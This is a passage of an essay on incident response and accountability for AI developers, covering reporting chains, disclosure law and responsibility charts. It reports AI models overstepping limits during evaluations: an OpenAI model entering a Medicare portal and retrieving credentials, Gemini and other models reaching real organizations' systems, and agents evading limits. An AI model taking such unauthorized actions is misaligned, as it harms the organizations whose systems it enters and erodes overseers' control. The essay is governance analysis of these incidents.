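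Evidence from other fields supports part of the case for leniency. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect aviation staff who reported their own mistakes, and reports from air traffic controllers rose many times over in the first year. The management scholar Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found that those with more open leadership tended to record more medication errors. She concluded that staff there were probably more willing to report them. Both results suggest that people are more candid when they fear punishment less, but neither shows that fewer people were harmed.

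There is less evidence for restorative justice in particular. Kaur, Dekker and colleagues (2019) studied an English health trust that had adopted it and reported economic benefits. The study covered one organization, had no comparison group, and Dekker was a co-author. An AI company can't infer from it whether its engineers would be more honest about a closed alert.

The experiments on automation bias suggest a reason to keep names in the record anyway, because people tended to make fewer errors when they expected to explain their decisions. A company that removes every name removes that expectation too. Operators can expect to explain a decision without expecting to lose their jobs over it.

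A practical compromise is to keep names in the decision records and use roles in the review that everyone reads. The French air accident investigators' report on Air France 447 similarly refers to the crew by their positions. Using roles gives little privacy in a small company, where everyone knows who was on duty that Saturday, and it gives senior people even less, since there is only one chief operating officer. This difference seems fair, because Firth had more power than Denny and more say over the conditions Denny worked under.

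Before an incident, the company should tell staff who can see the names in the record and what they may use them for. It could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they record promptly, with exceptions for concealment and recklessness. It can't promise that the record will stay inside the company. The Medibank ruling shows how little control a company has over that once a court is involved, so operators would have good reason to doubt such a promise.

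## When the incident crosses into another organization

A company's decision records stay inside the company, so an organization harmed by its AI system usually has to wait for the company to get in touch. For example, Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, waited 83 days to be contacted.

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's later statement that the model had difficulty finding the answer. The model then gained access to the non-public part of Services Australia's Medicare statistics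 service, where it retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

### Two chains and one email

On November 23, the minister responsible for the agency, Katy Gallagher, responded to a senator's request by giving parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline of events in Australian time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, also reports when the agency contacted other organizations.

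| Australian date (2026) | What happened | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The model enters the Medicare portal | |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 days |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 35.5 hours |
| September 14 | The team starts checking whether the security flaw is real | 3 days |
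| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | 1 day |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 days |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 3 days |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 days |

The email came 83 days after the access on either country's calendar. Many reports say 84 days because they count from the American date of the access, June 18, to the Australian date of the email.

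For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently couldn't report the access because nobody there had noticed it. It found the access only after the Hugging Face intrusion led it to search its earlier training and evaluation runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Prime Minister's office heard 38 days after August 12. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the government for the other nine.

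The government's nine days began when a message arrived in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and should have found the message within about 24 hours, so Thursday's check apparently missed it or didn't happen, and a weekend followed. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident no sooner than the Prime Minister's office did, although the Signals Directorate had known for four days by then.

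An outsider can trace the government's half of this chain much more closely than OpenAI's. The tabled documents identify Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, as the person who warned other technology executives on September 14. OpenAI's security team is known to have documented the access by a certain date, but no published source names whoever decided to wait or whoever chose the address. Parliament could get a minister to produce her officials' emails, but it got only a witness from OpenAI.

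That witness was Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to attend. Kwon apologised and told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

### The right address and the wrong reader

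OpenAI had sent its email to a working address that Services Australia set up so outside researchers could report flaws in its websites. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered the agency's security teams a briefing. It also disclosed that one of its models had already used the flaw to read internal files.

Services Australia treated the message mainly as a report of a flaw. Its staff set out to confirm that the flaw existed, and McDonald warned his colleagues of "a potential vulnerability". An analyst could do that check, but someone who could brief a minister also had to decide who in government should hear that an American company's AI model had entered a government system. That decision didn't depend on the check, because OpenAI had admitted the access in the email.

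The agency did not contact OpenAI until a week after confirming the flaw. The email could have been a hoax, and alarming a minister over one would have been embarrassing, but a call to the company would probably have settled within hours whether it was real.

OpenAI's half of the chain looks much the same. Its security team wrote to another security team through the usual security channel. The company had a more direct route, since Altman had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. OpenAI's security team had documented the access about three weeks before that meeting. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention the access.

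Either nobody had told Altman, which would mean OpenAI failed to escalate the matter internally, or somebody had, and he withheld it from the official he was meeting. Marles's recollection can't show which is true. Albanese said that Altman later acknowledged problems with protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. That sounds more like a failure to escalate, but it could describe either.

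Each organization could show that it had sent or processed the message properly, but for nine days the message reached nobody who could judge its importance to the government. Google's rule for handing over command of an outage would have required OpenAI to keep trying other contacts until a named official replied. OpenAI could also have opened with the most important point: "Our AI model entered your system without permission on June 18. Who is in charge of this at your end?"

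The same thing happened with the police. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the Prime Minister had described the hack to the country. An investigation might have achieved nothing, since the same report says the agent broke no current law, but nobody had referred that question to the police, whose job was to decide it.

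### When another company runs the test

The Medicare model got out during OpenAI's own training and evaluation. Developers also have outside companies test their models, so the first person to see a problem may work for one of those companies.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organizations while Irregular, a security company, was evaluating it. The test environment was supposed to be closed but was connected to the internet. Raftari treats the details as provisional because his only sources were press reports and the companies' statements. He also describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where another company's misconfigured test environment gave models live internet access even though their instructions described an offline simulation.

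| Question | Google's tests with Irregular | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the environment? | Irregular ran the evaluation | A third party |
| What stopped the model? | Google says Gemini stopped by itself, after it had got in | One research model stopped when it recognised a real target, while others carried on |
| Who told the affected organizations? | Google says they were notified, without specifying by whom | Anthropic says it notified those affected by an incident it found later |

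Neither account identifies a person who could have stopped the run. A model that stops itself after entering another organization's system shows some restraint, but the run still needs a person with the authority to stop it sooner.

Anthropic had deliberately removed the model's usual cyber safeguards, which is much easier to justify if the environment is closed. The third party controlled whether it was closed, so Anthropic relied on another company's conclusion without necessarily seeing the evidence for it. This is a form of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. A short test before each run could have checked the conclusion by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

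Google did not make the incidents public at first because it judged that they had not harmed the organizations. Those organizations could check that judgment for themselves once they heard about the incidents, apparently in late July, but other developers using similar test environments could not. An evaluator with several clients may be the first to notice that the same fault affects all of them, but its contracts may forbid it from warning one client about another's incident.

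Before the first run, a contract between a developer and an evaluator should therefore state who proves that the environment is closed, who watches the run, and who contacts an outside organization if a model reaches it. Both companies should be able to stop the run, since they may see different warning signs. Whichever company discovers the access should make the first call, because two legal departments could take weeks to agree on who should. The developer could then be responsible for the full explanation, as it knows the model best.

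### What the law would have required

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, though two do not yet apply in practice. California's and New York's laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Law | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Who receives it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; ten for a death; two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened | In practice from December 2, 2027, when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start |
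| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined along similar lines | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, according to the governor's office | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |

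The Medicare access would almost certainly not have triggered any of them. It injured nobody, it happened in Australia, and a research model looking up health statistics does not obviously fit the EU's high-risk categories. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A stricter trigger would not have been enough, because these reports go to a government authority and none of the three reporting duties requires a developer to notify the organization whose systems its model entered. OpenAI could have filed a complete report in California on August 13, and Services Australia might still have learned nothing until September.

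A separate EU rule, Article 55 of the AI Act, is closer to OpenAI's position. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for those companies allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia waited much longer than that, but the report again goes to a regulator.

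Australia had no law requiring disclosure, so the company could decide whether to disclose the incident, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. After a rapid review of the incident, the government accepted 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. According to HeadTopics, it has not announced the deadline, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

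Albanese also promised that national standards would specify a proper way to notify the government. That may be more useful than the deadline, because OpenAI could have met a 15-day limit by sending the same email to the same inbox on August 27.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

A deadline that starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident or "discovers" it depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The next table applies two of the time limits to the Medicare case, although neither law covered it. The last row assumes OpenAI finished investigating on the day it sent the email.

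| The clock starts when | Start | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Email of September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | June 19 | June 22 | July 4 | 80 or 68 days late |
| The security team has documented the access | August 12 | August 15 | August 27 | 26 or 14 days late |
| The company finishes investigating | September 10 | September 13 | September 25 | On time |

The first row is probably too harsh, because no person knew. OpenAI's systems had presumably recorded what the model did, but an unread log is a poor basis for saying that a company is aware of something. The last row lets the company set its own deadline, because a slow investigation would postpone the duty to report even if the staff running it had been sure of the main facts for weeks.

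Courts faced the same difficulty long before AI agents. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), investment managers had used their company's money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm without their board's knowledge. New Zealand law required the holder of such a stake to give notice as soon as it knew it had one. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the managers' knowledge was the company's. If only the board's knowledge counted, the board would have an incentive to pay as little attention as possible to what its managers were doing.

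The court based this result on the disclosure rule's purpose. Because the rule is meant to get information out quickly, a company's knowledge has to include what the people doing the work know. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have been aware by August 12 at the latest, because reviewing what the models had done was the security team's job. Whether Altman knew would not affect the deadline, though it would still matter a great deal in judging him.

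An American appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove that a company intended to deceive, because facts known separately by different people do not by themselves amount to an intention.

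A rule that combines what a company's teams know is stricter on companies whose teams don't talk to each other. It would make little difference in the Medicare case, where one team apparently had the important facts. It could matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where separate groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the agents' behaviour. The rule gives a company a strong reason to get its teams to share information, but it can also start a time limit on a date when no individual could have known it was running.

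Outside evaluators also make it harder to establish when a developer became aware of an incident. If Irregular's staff saw Gemini enter a real system on a Monday and told Google on Friday, Google might say that it became aware on Friday. Under European data protection law, a company that handles personal data for another must report a breach to that client without undue delay, and European regulators treat the client as aware once it has been told. An AI law could apply the same rule, provided that it penalised evaluators who delayed telling the developer.

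The wording of the reporting trigger matters too. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act under which the 72 hours would also start once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The governor's summary of the final agreement uses the word "determining" instead. Lawyers will argue over either phrase, but the first is harder to exploit, because a company can delay a determination by not meeting to make one and has less control over when its staff have good reason to believe something.

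Australia plans to make it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its models. Edison writes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has yet to define how much a company must know, or how negligent it must be, to commit the offence. A developer reading the draft law will want to know which employees could make the company criminally liable by receiving a message.

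It can also be unclear when the recipient knew about the incident. A court might find that OpenAI notified Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when the email reached an official address, although nobody there read it for another day and a half. A reporting law should require the company to keep trying until a person acknowledges the notice.

### Telling people before the facts are in

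Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company now plans to notify affected organizations immediately and then send regular updates.

The main argument for this is that the affected organization can act. OpenAI's staff knew of a way into a government system for 29 days while the people who could repair it did not. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours, down from about two and a half years. He was arguing for new laws, and the figure needs a better source, but 29 days would be too long even if the true average were a week.

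The affected organization may also know things that the developer can't find out. OpenAI's review identified activity at three other Australian bodies, including Victoria's health department, where agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. According to IT-Online, OpenAI considered it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. The agency could probably have answered that question quickly, while OpenAI could not have answered it through further internal investigation.

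The main drawback of warning another organization immediately is the risk of a false alarm. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and a search that large will turn up many things that look like intrusions but aren't. Suppose a proper investigation takes 29 days, roughly as long as OpenAI's, and an organization needs four days to check a warning, about as long as Services Australia took from finding the email to confirming the flaw. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is correct. If a day of needless checking is as bad as a day of unrepaired exposure, an immediate warning is worthwhile when 29*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 12%. For a system that holds sensitive data, a day of exposure is probably much worse than a day of checking, so the threshold should be lower.

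The calculation ignores that a developer who sends a quick warning saves its own time by leaving the checking to the recipient. An agency that received ten false warnings in a month would take the eleventh less seriously, just as OpenAI's responders might with their own alerts. A developer can limit this by stating how sure it is and what evidence would change its assessment. It should also tell the recipient when a warning turns out to be wrong, so that nobody keeps working on it.

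Partial notices can also mislead. In its email of September 10, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On September 28, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its fuller account of the incident listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The earlier statement may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but a busy reader could easily have concluded from it that the credentials didn't need to be replaced.

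OpenAI had waited 29 days, partly to get the details right, and still got this one wrong. Reassuring statements in an early notice should therefore require more evidence than alarming ones. "Our model entered your system" is worth sending as soon as it is probably true, because the recipient can check it. The developer should say "It did not take your credentials" only after somebody has looked everywhere the evidence might be. Until then, the developer should say it doesn't know and suggest that the recipient replace the credentials anyway.

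Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That is a better standard than OpenAI met, but it applies only to incidents a company has found. Anthropic's first review of its own evaluations covered 141,006 sessions and identified three incidents. Raftari reports that it missed a fourth, from January, because it left some sessions out, and that the company disclosed that incident in September. The affected parties would have waited about eight months even if Anthropic had told them the day it found out.

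Kwon said OpenAI would check its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more notices are likely. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that the company had revealed a further hack of an Australian government agency by October 2. For each incident, OpenAI could publish the dates when its staff first suspected the access, when they were confident of it, and when a named person at the affected organization acknowledged the warning.

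## Assigning responsibility by name before an incident

A developer can get a warning to the right person only if the other organization has decided who that person is. Managers disagree about who that person is even when the AI system belongs to their own company.

Researchers at the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* on October 13, 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, they asked more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to owners, who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. About a quarter each chose the employee using the system, that person's manager and the company's risk team. Roughly one in ten chose the vendor, and about as many didn't know.

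Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because who is responsible depends on the error. Entrepreneur describes an electronics company where a marketing employee's mistaken prompt led an AI tool to list a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours. The employee caused the mistake, but someone else may have decided that the tool could publish prices without a check. Respondents may also have understood "responsible" differently.

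The survey compares people at different companies, so the responses could split even if every company had a clear answer. Surveys about people's own workplaces are more worrying. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in one such survey, by the advisory firm Pearl Meyer, only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. Some boards may therefore think the matter is settled when their executives don't. When Pearl Meyer asked corporate leaders who was accountable for AI strategy, the most common answer, from 32%, was top management as a group (Fortune, 2026), which comes close to naming nobody.

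Operators may be even less sure who is responsible. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed by the software company Asana in 2025 did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the Wharton study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is accountable, they most often say they have never thought about it (interview relayed in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*).

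### Responsibility charts

Many companies settle such questions with a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart after its four roles. The bus company from the earlier example might have this one for changes to its refund agent:

| Role | Meaning | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Does the work | An engineer |
| Accountable | Has the final say and answers for the result | The product manager |
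| Consulted | Gives an opinion before the decision | The heads of customer service, security and legal |
| Informed | Hears about the decision afterwards | The chief operating officer |

This works well on an ordinary day. On the snowy Saturday when the agent sent false cancellation notices, pausing it would have counted as a change, so the incident lead would have needed the product manager and three other people. If the chance of reaching the product manager within ten minutes were 90%, and the chance for each of the others were 80%, the chance of reaching all four would be only 46%. The operator who first saw the problem isn't on the chart. The chief operating officer, who decided to restart the agent, is listed only as someone to tell afterwards.

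The chart also has no times on it, so it doesn't show that command of that response passed from one person to another at 11:05. A regulator who relied on the chart a year later would question the product manager, who may have been away that day.

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* suggests splitting the accountable role between the people who use an agent and those who build and tune it, with at least one human role overseeing agents in every part of a business. The split could settle some of the disagreement in the Wharton survey. But in an incident, the user sees the harm first and the builder understands the cause, so each has a good claim to decide.

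A company therefore needs a second chart for incidents, arranged by decision. An AI developer's might look like this invented one:

| Decision | Who holds it | If they don't answer within ten minutes | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an evaluation | The on-call security lead or the on-call alignment lead, each acting alone | The operator may stop it | Live agent activity and earlier alerts about the same behaviour |
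| Restart it | The head of evaluations, with the incident lead's written agreement | It stays off | The cause, the repair and any open doubts |
| Warn another organization | The head of security | The incident lead sends the warning | What the agents reached, and whom to call |
| Tell the public | The chief executive | That week's deputy decides | The incident lead's own summary, unedited |

The third column has different rules for stopping and restarting because silence should never be enough to restart a system. The roles stay fixed, and a duty roster shows who fills each one and from when. With such a chart, someone at OpenAI would have known that the June 27 and July 7 decisions were theirs, and someone would have had to decide on August 12 whether to write to Services Australia.

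Companies should keep AI agents off both charts. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports on a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers reviewed documents with planted errors. Researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents and told others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Almost a quarter of the managers said their company listed AI agents on organization or work charts.

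The label made little difference across the whole sample. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's. They also assigned about nine percentage points less accountability to the manager and eight points more to the AI system, according to the paper as quoted in Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. The result covers one subgroup, and the researchers counted only 813 responses as reliable, so it needs replicating. Still, a company gains nothing by listing an agent as accountable, because a forum can't impose consequences on the agent.

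### What British banks have to write down

British banks have had to assign responsibility by name since 2016, when the Senior Managers Regime took effect. Parliament created the regime after a parliamentary commission complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

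Under the regime, anyone taking one of a bank's most senior jobs needs a regulator's approval first. The application includes a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person will be in charge of, and the bank keeps a map of how all the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that area at the time. The regulator can penalise that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement.

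Not knowing about a problem is therefore a poor defence for a manager who should have asked about it. Cruise's investigators took a similar view of its chief executive, but they could only criticise him.

The regime also covers handovers between senior managers. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, requires a bank to take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need. Under its guidance, that information includes unresolved breaches, and judgement and opinion as well as facts and figures. A new head of technology should therefore be told of any doubts their predecessor had about a supplier. These rules suit jobs that change hands every few years. A company can't ask a regulator to approve a new incident lead at every shift change, so it would still need a procedure for transferring command.

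The TSB case shows what the regulators expect of a named manager. In April 2018, TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform run by SABIS, a company in the same Spanish banking group. The platform failed immediately, locking many customers out of their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

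The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly. He had relied on SABIS's assurance that it was ready to run the platform without looking closely enough at the evidence for that claim. Executives at an AI company could easily do the same when an outside evaluator says that a test environment is closed. The regulator treated accepting the assurance as a decision and held Abarca responsible for it. But the fine came five years after the failure, even though everyone knew from the start who was responsible.

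Whether the regime prevents failures is less clear. The Prudential Regulation Authority reported in a 2020 evaluation that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The regulators have also publicly penalised few senior managers, which could mean that the threat of penalties works or that the regulators rarely carry it out.

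In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators consulted on reforms that aim to halve the regime's burden on firms. The first rule changes are planned for mid-2026, and others need legislation. Currently, when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a temporary replacement can do the job for 12 weeks without approval, but the regulator has to approve a permanent one within that time. One proposal would require only that the firm apply within the 12 weeks. This would give firms more time to choose well, but the person in charge for those months might be someone no regulator has examined, so the firm's own records of who took over, and when, would matter more.

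AI developers face no rules this strict. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models should define who is responsible for managing serious risks, but no regulator approves those people or holds a statement of each person's responsibilities.

### A duty to pass bad news up

US courts can sometimes hold executives liable to their own companies for ignoring warning signs. Much of this law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated.

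Delaware courts had long required directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee a company. In January 2023, in a case against McDonald's, the judge Travis Laster held that officers owe this duty too. Shareholders claimed that the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed colleagues himself. Laster rejected Fairhurst's argument that only directors owe the duty. An officer must try in good faith to gather information about their own area and must report red flags to their superiors or the board. The duty is usually limited to that area, although an officer may also need to report a serious enough sign from elsewhere.

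By that reasoning, an AI company's head of security who learned that agents were evading their limits would have to tell the chief executive or the board. If the danger were obvious enough, calling it a research problem might not excuse a failure to report it.

Such claims are very hard to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, for example that the officer knew about the problem and deliberately ignored it, so an honest misjudgement isn't enough. The judge in *Caremark* (1996), the case that founded the doctrine, called such a claim possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders can usually bring it only if they show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. The board could then decide for itself whether to sue Fairhurst,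 so Laster dismissed the claim against Fairhurst as well.

In *Segway v. Cai*, decided that December, another Delaware judge dismissed a claim against a company's former president. She held that officers are liable for bad faith and that the duty of oversight does not cover everyday business problems. An on-call engineer at OpenAI would face even less risk of liability, because the duty applies to officers and mistaken advice isn't bad faith.

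The duty may help shareholders obtain records more than it helps them win damages. Delaware lets shareholders inspect some of a company's documents before they sue, and they often use this right to look for ignored warnings. But in 2025 the state narrowed the right mainly to formal materials such as board minutes, so a warning that an officer raised only in a chat channel will be harder to find.

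### What AI developers have promised

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for the research organization SaferAI, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 50% if the framework addresses it in some detail but with important gaps, and 100% if the commitment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

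The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the governance criteria directly concern who decides what in an incident.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naming who owns each risk | Microsoft 75%; Anthropic and NVIDIA 50% | Seven of the 12 at 10% or below |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI 75% | Cohere and xAI 10% |
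| Escalation and incident response | NVIDIA 75%; Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver at 10% or below |

Developers seem to have thought most about decisions they can schedule, such as whether to release a model. They have written less about who owns a risk between those decisions and how that person learns of problems. Microsoft ranked first on ownership but near the bottom on escalation. The advice at OpenAI on June 27 came in the less documented period between decisions, because nobody was deciding whether to release anything that day.

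NVIDIA received its 75% for committing to regular safety drills. That commitment is a better sign than a longer document, because a company running a drill can discover that the person named in its framework has left.

The good scores in the second row also warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues credit the leading frameworks with stating who decides and on what basis, but conclude elsewhere that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Both can be true. OpenAI, for example, scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but its leaders can make decisions without the group. A reviewer would need to know whether they had bypassed it.

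The scores cover only published documents, so they don't show whether a company does more or less than it publishes. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. But a developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most of what the median developer lacks is already in competitors' frameworks.

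At least one score is out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A company that makes a pause conditional on its lead over competitors needs to name whoever judges that lead, because that person partly decides whether it pauses.

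### Going around the chain

Even a well-designed reporting chain can fail if one person in it refuses to pass on bad news. Before the Challenger launch, two managers at NASA's Marshall centre kept the engineers' objections from the people deciding whether to fly. An organization needs a second way to report problems upward that doesn't go through the same people.

SB 53, the California law on frontier models, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but it doesn't have to turn out to be true. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel,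 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

This route would probably not have helped much at OpenAI in May. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few people would have seen such a risk in agents leaving each other notes. The law doesn't cover contractors, so someone working for an outside evaluator might have no protection. A report made in late May might not have reached the directors until late August, which is soon enough for them to notice a pattern but far too late to stop an evaluation.

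A protected reporting channel also depends on leaders not interfering with it. In 2016, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a senior employee he had hired. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. The Senior Managers Regime helped by giving them power over the person at the top of the normal reporting chain.

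An independent technical authority works faster because its holder takes part in the decision. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended that engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule should control NASA's technical requirements and all waivers to them. Their funding would come directly from headquarters, so a programme manager couldn't punish them by cutting it.

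In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching a shuttle until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. It launched on July 4 and returned safely.

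The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since shuttles had survived foam strikes before. But it is clear that he accepted the risk and had heard the objections. Thiokol's managers had hidden the same kind of disagreement behind a single signed recommendation 20 years earlier.

An AI developer could copy this by giving a senior alignment researcher a formal say over restarting evaluations, with a budget and pay that don't depend on release dates. The chief executive could still overrule the researcher, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. The researcher might still come to share the company's eagerness to move on, so the board should occasionally ask how many restarts the researcher has opposed.

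### Making scapegoats

Critics of naming one responsible person worry that the organization will blame that person without looking for other causes. They also expect the person to act defensively by refusing every risk, escalating trivial matters or demanding paperwork solely for their own protection.

*Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives in the United States, commissioned in May 2026 by Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents. Three in four thought IT leaders would take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, and almost a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use, and a similar share said their teams knew less about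 how those agents worked than employees elsewhere did.

Workato profits from this anxiety, and the executives were predicting what would happen to them. But if they are right, their companies have already chosen them to take the blame without giving them the means to prevent the problem, which would make them moral crumple zones.

The usual advice is to give the responsible person information and the power to act. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says an AI workflow without a named owner shouldn't be running, and the article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend it. Catalyst goes further and argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights and managers' authority. Its evidence comes from a survey of 2,891 European leaders about how companies manage inclusion, a very different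 problem, but Raftari makes a similar point about AI evaluations.

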